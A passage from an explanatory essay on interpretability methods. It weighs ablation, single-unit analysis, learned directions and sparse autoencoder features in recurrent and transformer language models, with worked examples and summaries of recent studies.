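If the analyst ablates two cells one at a time and counts how often the closing mark is the most likely character, neither cell seems to matter, even though the log odds of the closing mark fall by 4 each time. Ablating both cells together also reveals the effect, but a network of 4,096 units has more than eight million pairs, so the analyst needs a reason to test a particular pair, such as a high correlation between the two cells.

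*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives redundancy as one reason ablation studies of selectivity conflict. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), one follow-up study agreed with Morcos and colleagues when it ablated units one at a time, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it ablated many together.

Ablation can also make a unit look more important than it is. Suppose a cell stays near 0.9 on every character, and the gates of other cells depend on that constant input. Setting the cell to zero shifts those gates at every step and may ruin the model's handling of quotations, although the cell carries no information about them. Fixing the cell at its average value would change almost nothing.

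Fixing a unit at its average does not always do less damage than setting it to zero, however. In Morcos and colleagues' image networks, it did more. The units in those networks can't go below zero, and zero usually means that a feature is absent, so the average probably gives the rest of the network a weak signal of the feature in every image. An analyst can avoid the problems with both methods by replacing the cell's value with its value in another passage, which is always a value the network produces in normal use.

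Whichever replacement the analyst chooses, they should compare the unit under test with units that vary about as much. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five units most useful to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, while removing random units made a negligible difference. But random units may be a weak control, as random directions were in the transformer studies of sentiment.

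Ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop a selective unit. *Selectivity considered harmful* tests this by adding a term to the training objective that discourages selectivity, then measuring the network's performance. The LSTM equivalent would be to penalise any single cell that tracks quotations and check whether the model still closes them. If the model did, a quote cell would be one convenient solution among several, even in a network where ablating it badly hurts performance.

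### Learned features under the same checks

Researchers now apply labels such as "coffee" to sparse autoencoder features more often than to units, and they usually base each label on the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Two recent studies tested such features for missed cases and false alarms.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature fails to activate on text similar to the text that activates it. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. The method doesn't require a label for the feature, so a bad label can't cause a low score. In an autoencoder with about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had high interpretability scores. Of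 these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth.

The quality of the new passages did not explain the failures. Human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that did activate it.

Only about 6 per cent of the interpretable features missed half or more of their cases. But Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoders. Average sensitivity also fell with autoencoder size, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million. One known cause of such gaps is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, does not activate when a more specific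 one, such as one for algebra, is active. A quote cell could have a similar gap if another cell activated in its place inside nested quotations.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes false alarms. In Llama 3.1 8B, a feature with the automatic label "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", because it was responding to the letters "coff". A feature labelled as referring to Morocco responded to other words containing "mor", and one labelled as exposure to hazards responded to the exposure of a photograph. Dalvi and colleagues' month unit similarly responded to the word "presidential".

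The coffee example also shows that an intervention can support a wrong label. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model replaced "coffin" with words such as "casket". If they had suppressed it only in sentences about drinks, and coffee had disappeared from the output, they would have taken this as confirmation that the feature meant coffee. An analyst therefore has to include look-alikes in the causal test as well as the activation test.

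Not every feature failed. Another coffee feature, from a middle layer of the same model, responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and suppressing it removed coffee from the output. Ronge and colleagues say their hand-picked examples are not representative, so the study shows that such errors occur in published features but not how common they are.

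## Choosing between single units, directions and learned features

The quote and number cells in LSTMs are single units, while Ronge and colleagues' coffee feature is a direction that a sparse autoencoder learned. An analyst studying a new recurrent model has to choose which kind to test. Single units need no extra training, and a layer has only a few hundred or a few thousand of them. Directions can combine all the units, but there are infinitely many, so the analyst needs labels or a criterion such as variance to choose one. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of directions without needing labels, but the list can change with the autoencoder's random starting weights. The best choice depends on how the network stores information and reads it back.

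### Why gates favour single cells

Rotating a transformer's residual stream leaves the model essentially unchanged if the matrices that read from and write to the stream change to match. This is why the sentiment direction did not line up with single units.

An LSTM's cell state doesn't allow this. Let $F_t$ be the matrix with the forget gates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If a rotation $Q$ turns the cell state into $c' = Qc$, the update becomes

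$$c'_t = (Q F_t Q^\top)\,c'_{t-1} + Q(i_t \odot g_t)$$

An LSTM can apply this only if $QF_tQ^\top$ is also diagonal, because a forget gate only scales each cell's own value. In general, $QF_tQ^\top$ is not diagonal.

For example, suppose a network has to store the subject's number, $A$, and the latest noun's number, $B$, each coded as 1 or −1. With one cell for each, it can keep $A$ and erase $B$ by setting the forget gates to 1 and 0. Suppose instead that it stores $(A+B)/\sqrt2$ in one cell and $(A-B)/\sqrt2$ in the other. If $A$ and $B$ are both 1, the cells hold 1.41 and 0. Erasing $B$ should leave 0.71 in both, but no forget gate can turn 0 into 0.71.

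The network can get around this because the gates and the candidate read $h$ through dense weight matrices. It could close both forget gates and recompute the two values from $h$ through the candidate. But the information would then pass through the output gate and two tanh functions at every step, which makes it harder to preserve over many steps. So the gates favour single cells for long-term storage but do not guarantee them. They matter less for information that the network needs only briefly. This fits the English LSTM, where two units carry the subject's number over long distances and ten others track the number of the latest noun.

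Dense weights also let the network read any direction in $h$. The choice between "greets" and "greet" depends on a weighted sum over all the number units, so it can make sense to study a single cell to learn how the network stores number, and a direction to learn how it chooses the verb form.

If two cells always have the same forget gate, rotating them into each other changes nothing in $F_t$. The gates therefore separate groups of units whose gates open and close at different times, but not the units within a group. Csordás, Potts and colleagues observed such groups in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. In a network with 1,024 units, different units closed their update gates sharply at different positions, and the timing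 was the same for every input. Each position's symbol stayed in its own group of units. Within a group, the gates give no reason to expect any one unit to represent one symbol.

### Holding several items at once

Holding several items in memory can favour single units even in a network without gates. Suppose four units code "cat" as 1100, "dog" as 0011, "pig" as 1010 and "hen" as 0101. Adding the patterns for "cat" and "dog" gives 1111, and so does adding those for "pig" and "hen", so this sum doesn't show which pair the network is holding. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. With one unit for each animal, every pair gives a different pattern.

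In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once over the same set of units. The network developed units for individual letters and words, and it developed more of them when it had to hold more words.

Holding several items is not sufficient, however, since an earlier recurrent network by Botvinick and Plaut recalled lists of letters using a distributed code. To find out what made the difference, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, trained networks with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of up to nine invented words. Each of the 1,000 possible words combined one of ten first consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten endings. A network trained on 30 of these words recalled them but failed almost completely on new ones, while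 a network trained on 300 also recalled new words very well.

The researchers found local codes in the networks that could recall new words, both by examining the units' activations and by removing hidden units one at a time. A network that has to store unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts may therefore benefit from a unit for each part. But the inputs in these simulations already had one unit per speech sound, which may have encouraged hidden units of the same kind, so the result may not extend to networks that read ordinary text.

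### Why concepts may not match units

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that units correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use, so that the activity of many units represents what a traditional model represents with one symbol. On this view, a unit that is hard to label may still have a consistent role that everyday words are too coarse to describe. Smolensky offered this as a hypothesis that defines an approach to cognition, not as a finding about trained networks. It is hard to refute, since anyone who fails to name a unit can say that its meaning lies below the level of concepts. The number units are a counterexample to its strongest form, because grammatical number is a concept with a name.

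Superposition explains the mismatch more specifically, since it forces features to share units. In small artificial models, frequent and important features tend to get their own dimensions, while rarer features share dimensions.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for both single neurons and combinations of neurons that track properties of text in seven Pythia transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For more than 100 properties, they trained classifiers that could use at most $k$ neurons, and varied $k$. In the early layers, the phrase "social security" corresponded to a combination of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to track broader properties, such as whether the text was Python code. The researchers say they could not prove that any neuron responds to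 only one thing.

The same procedure works for a recurrent network. If accuracy on new text barely improves beyond $k = 1$, the property probably has a local code. If accuracy keeps rising until the classifier uses hundreds of units, the analyst should look for a direction.

Directions carry a risk that single units do not. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which a network with two units can illustrate. Unit A is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, but nothing in the network reads it. Unit B is always 0, but the output would change if it moved. Now take the direction $d = (0.71, 0.71)$, and give a singular sentence the value along $d$ that a plural sentence has:

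$$(-1, 0) + 1.41 \times (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)$$

Unit B is now 1, so the model's answer changes, although the model never uses B for number. Swapping either unit alone would have no effect. Tigges and colleagues used this kind of swap to study sentiment. They found their most effective direction by searching for the largest change in output, which could favour directions like $d$. Using the difference between the average states of the two classes, which here points along A, avoids this problem.

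### Items stored at different magnitudes

Both units and directions can miss how a network stores a sequence. Csordás and colleagues' smaller GRUs also learned to repeat the symbols, and even those with 48 units reproduced 95 per cent of the test sequences exactly. To find where the hidden state stored each symbol, the researchers learned a rotation of it and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position in the sequence. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from another run and checked whether the network repeated the sequence with the new symbols. They also tried this with pairs of neighbouring symbols.

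The third test assumed that each symbol has one direction, whatever its position, and that the position sets the magnitude at which the network adds it. The table shows the percentage of times each intervention produced exactly the expected sequence.

| Units in the GRU | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair | Same directions at different magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
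| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

A simplified example shows how magnitudes can store order. Let the symbol a be the vector (1, 0) and b be (0, 1), and scale them by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the first, second and third positions. The sequence "aba" becomes

$$1 \times (1,0) + 0.1 \times (0,1) + 0.01 \times (1,0) = (1.01,\ 0.1)$$

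The first coordinate is the largest, so the first symbol is a. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second is b, and subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the third is a. The GRU can do something similar as it repeats the sequence, because it receives each symbol it produces as its next input and can remove that symbol from its state.

A linear probe has trouble with such a code. These are all eight possible sequences, in order of the first coordinate:

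| Sequence | aaa | aab | aba | abb | baa | bab | bba | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |

The two coordinates always add up to 1.11, so the second adds no information. A threshold at 0.5 identifies the first symbol every time. But the second symbol is a in the first two sequences, b in the next two, a in the next two and b in the last two, so the best single threshold is right for only six of the eight. The best threshold for the third symbol is right for five.

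In the 64-unit GRUs, neither linear probes nor small neural networks could decode the whole sequence at once, but probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. A failed probe, even a nonlinear one, therefore does not show that information is missing from a hidden state.

The gates produced these magnitudes. In a 64-unit GRU, all the update gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the last. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small networks used magnitudes to save space. Separate directions for 30 symbols in nine positions would require 270 directions in 64 dimensions, while the magnitude code needs only 30.

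The magnitude intervention also worked in the largest networks, which have separate groups of units for each position. This does not show that those networks use magnitudes, because Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention can imitate sharp gates by giving different units different rates of decay. The evidence that the small networks use magnitudes is that this intervention succeeded and the other two failed. A version that fixed the parameters controlling how magnitude changes with position reached only 21 per cent.

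This code suits tasks in which the network reads items back in a fixed order. It would be much less useful if the network needed the fifth item first. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs can learn it too, but did not test them. A language model rarely has to repeat a list, but a plain recurrent network might store nested brackets this way because it also has to recover them in a fixed order.

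### Neurons and learned features in transformers

The argument about coordinates also applies inside a transformer's feed-forward layers. These layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, then mix the neurons through a matrix and add the result to the residual stream. Single coordinates should therefore be more meaningful before the mixing than after it.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared single units with learned features in Llama 3.1 8B, using the agreement sentences from Marks and colleagues' study. Earlier comparisons had measured units at the layer's output, after the neurons' activations had been mixed together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, the circuits needed about a hundredth as many nodes. Switching to the attribution method from *RelP* closed the remaining gap with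 autoencoder features. About 200 neurons then almost fully reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating them almost removed it. Part of the advantage that earlier work attributed to learned features therefore came from measuring units at the layer's output instead of using the neurons' activations.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects, picked out 23 by hand and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of every group except "state" altered the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

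However, finding a small circuit does not show that each of its neurons has one meaning. A neuron can be essential for agreement and also respond to unrelated text. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Learned features have other problems. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that studies often merge: that an autoencoder recovers the true features, that people can interpret them, that the model computes with them, and that they are useful for some task. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others. In artificial data with 128 known features, one type of autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4 per cent when it could use 50. In a test of steering Llama towards a chosen language, steering with the difference between average activations scored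 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while an autoencoder version scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

Interventions on learned features also need care, because an autoencoder never reproduces the activation exactly. If the analyst replaces $h$ with an edited reconstruction, the model loses the reconstruction error as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change to the original activation:

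$$h' = h + \sum_j (s'_j - s_j)\,d_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the feature's original strength and $s'_j$ its new one.

Researchers usually can't check whether an autoencoder has found the right features, because no one knows what those features are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model with known features and trained it on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each token, so its output is always a sum of eight known vectors. Short descriptions of these neurons, written by a language model, predicted when they would be active with 86.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For an ordinary transformer with the same loss, the figure was 60.5 per cent.

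They then trained an autoencoder on one layer's output, giving it the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. The average cosine between each true vector and its closest learned direction was 0.465, while 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.709. The autoencoder found some of the structure, but its typical feature was far from any neuron that the layer used. The test may be harsher than it looks, because many different sets of vectors could reconstruct the outputs about equally well, and identifying the set the layer uses requires the input.

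### Learned features in an LSTM

To train a sparse autoencoder on an LSTM, an analyst must first choose between the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$. The hidden state is closer to what autoencoders usually receive in transformers, since the rest of the network reads it through matrices. The cell state holds the long-term memory, but a memory's direction can change over time if the forget gates differ across cells. Suppose a word writes (0.6, 0.8) into two cells whose forget gates are 1 and 0.5. Three steps later, (0.6, 0.1) remains, which is 44 degrees away from the original direction. An autoencoder trained on the cell states could return several features for the same memory at different ages. Training it on what each step writes, $i_t \odot g_t$, would avoid this problem but would not show how long each item lasts.

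An autoencoder would also describe a magnitude code incompletely. For the state (1.01, 0.1) in the example above, it might correctly find the directions for a and b, with strengths of 1.01 and 0.1. A label such as "the sequence contains a" would then be true but would omit that a came first and third. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores its position in a line on a curve, which poses a similar difficulty because each feature covers only part of the curve.

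Arora and colleagues argue that any new method for learning features should be compared with single neurons. This comparison takes little compute in an LSTM, as Lakretz and colleagues showed by ablating each of their model's 1,300 units. If a learned feature affects verb agreement no more than unit 776 or 988 does, the autoencoder has added little for that task. It would be more useful to test the autoencoder on the ten short-range units or the syntax units that no one could interpret, because studying one unit at a time explained much less there.
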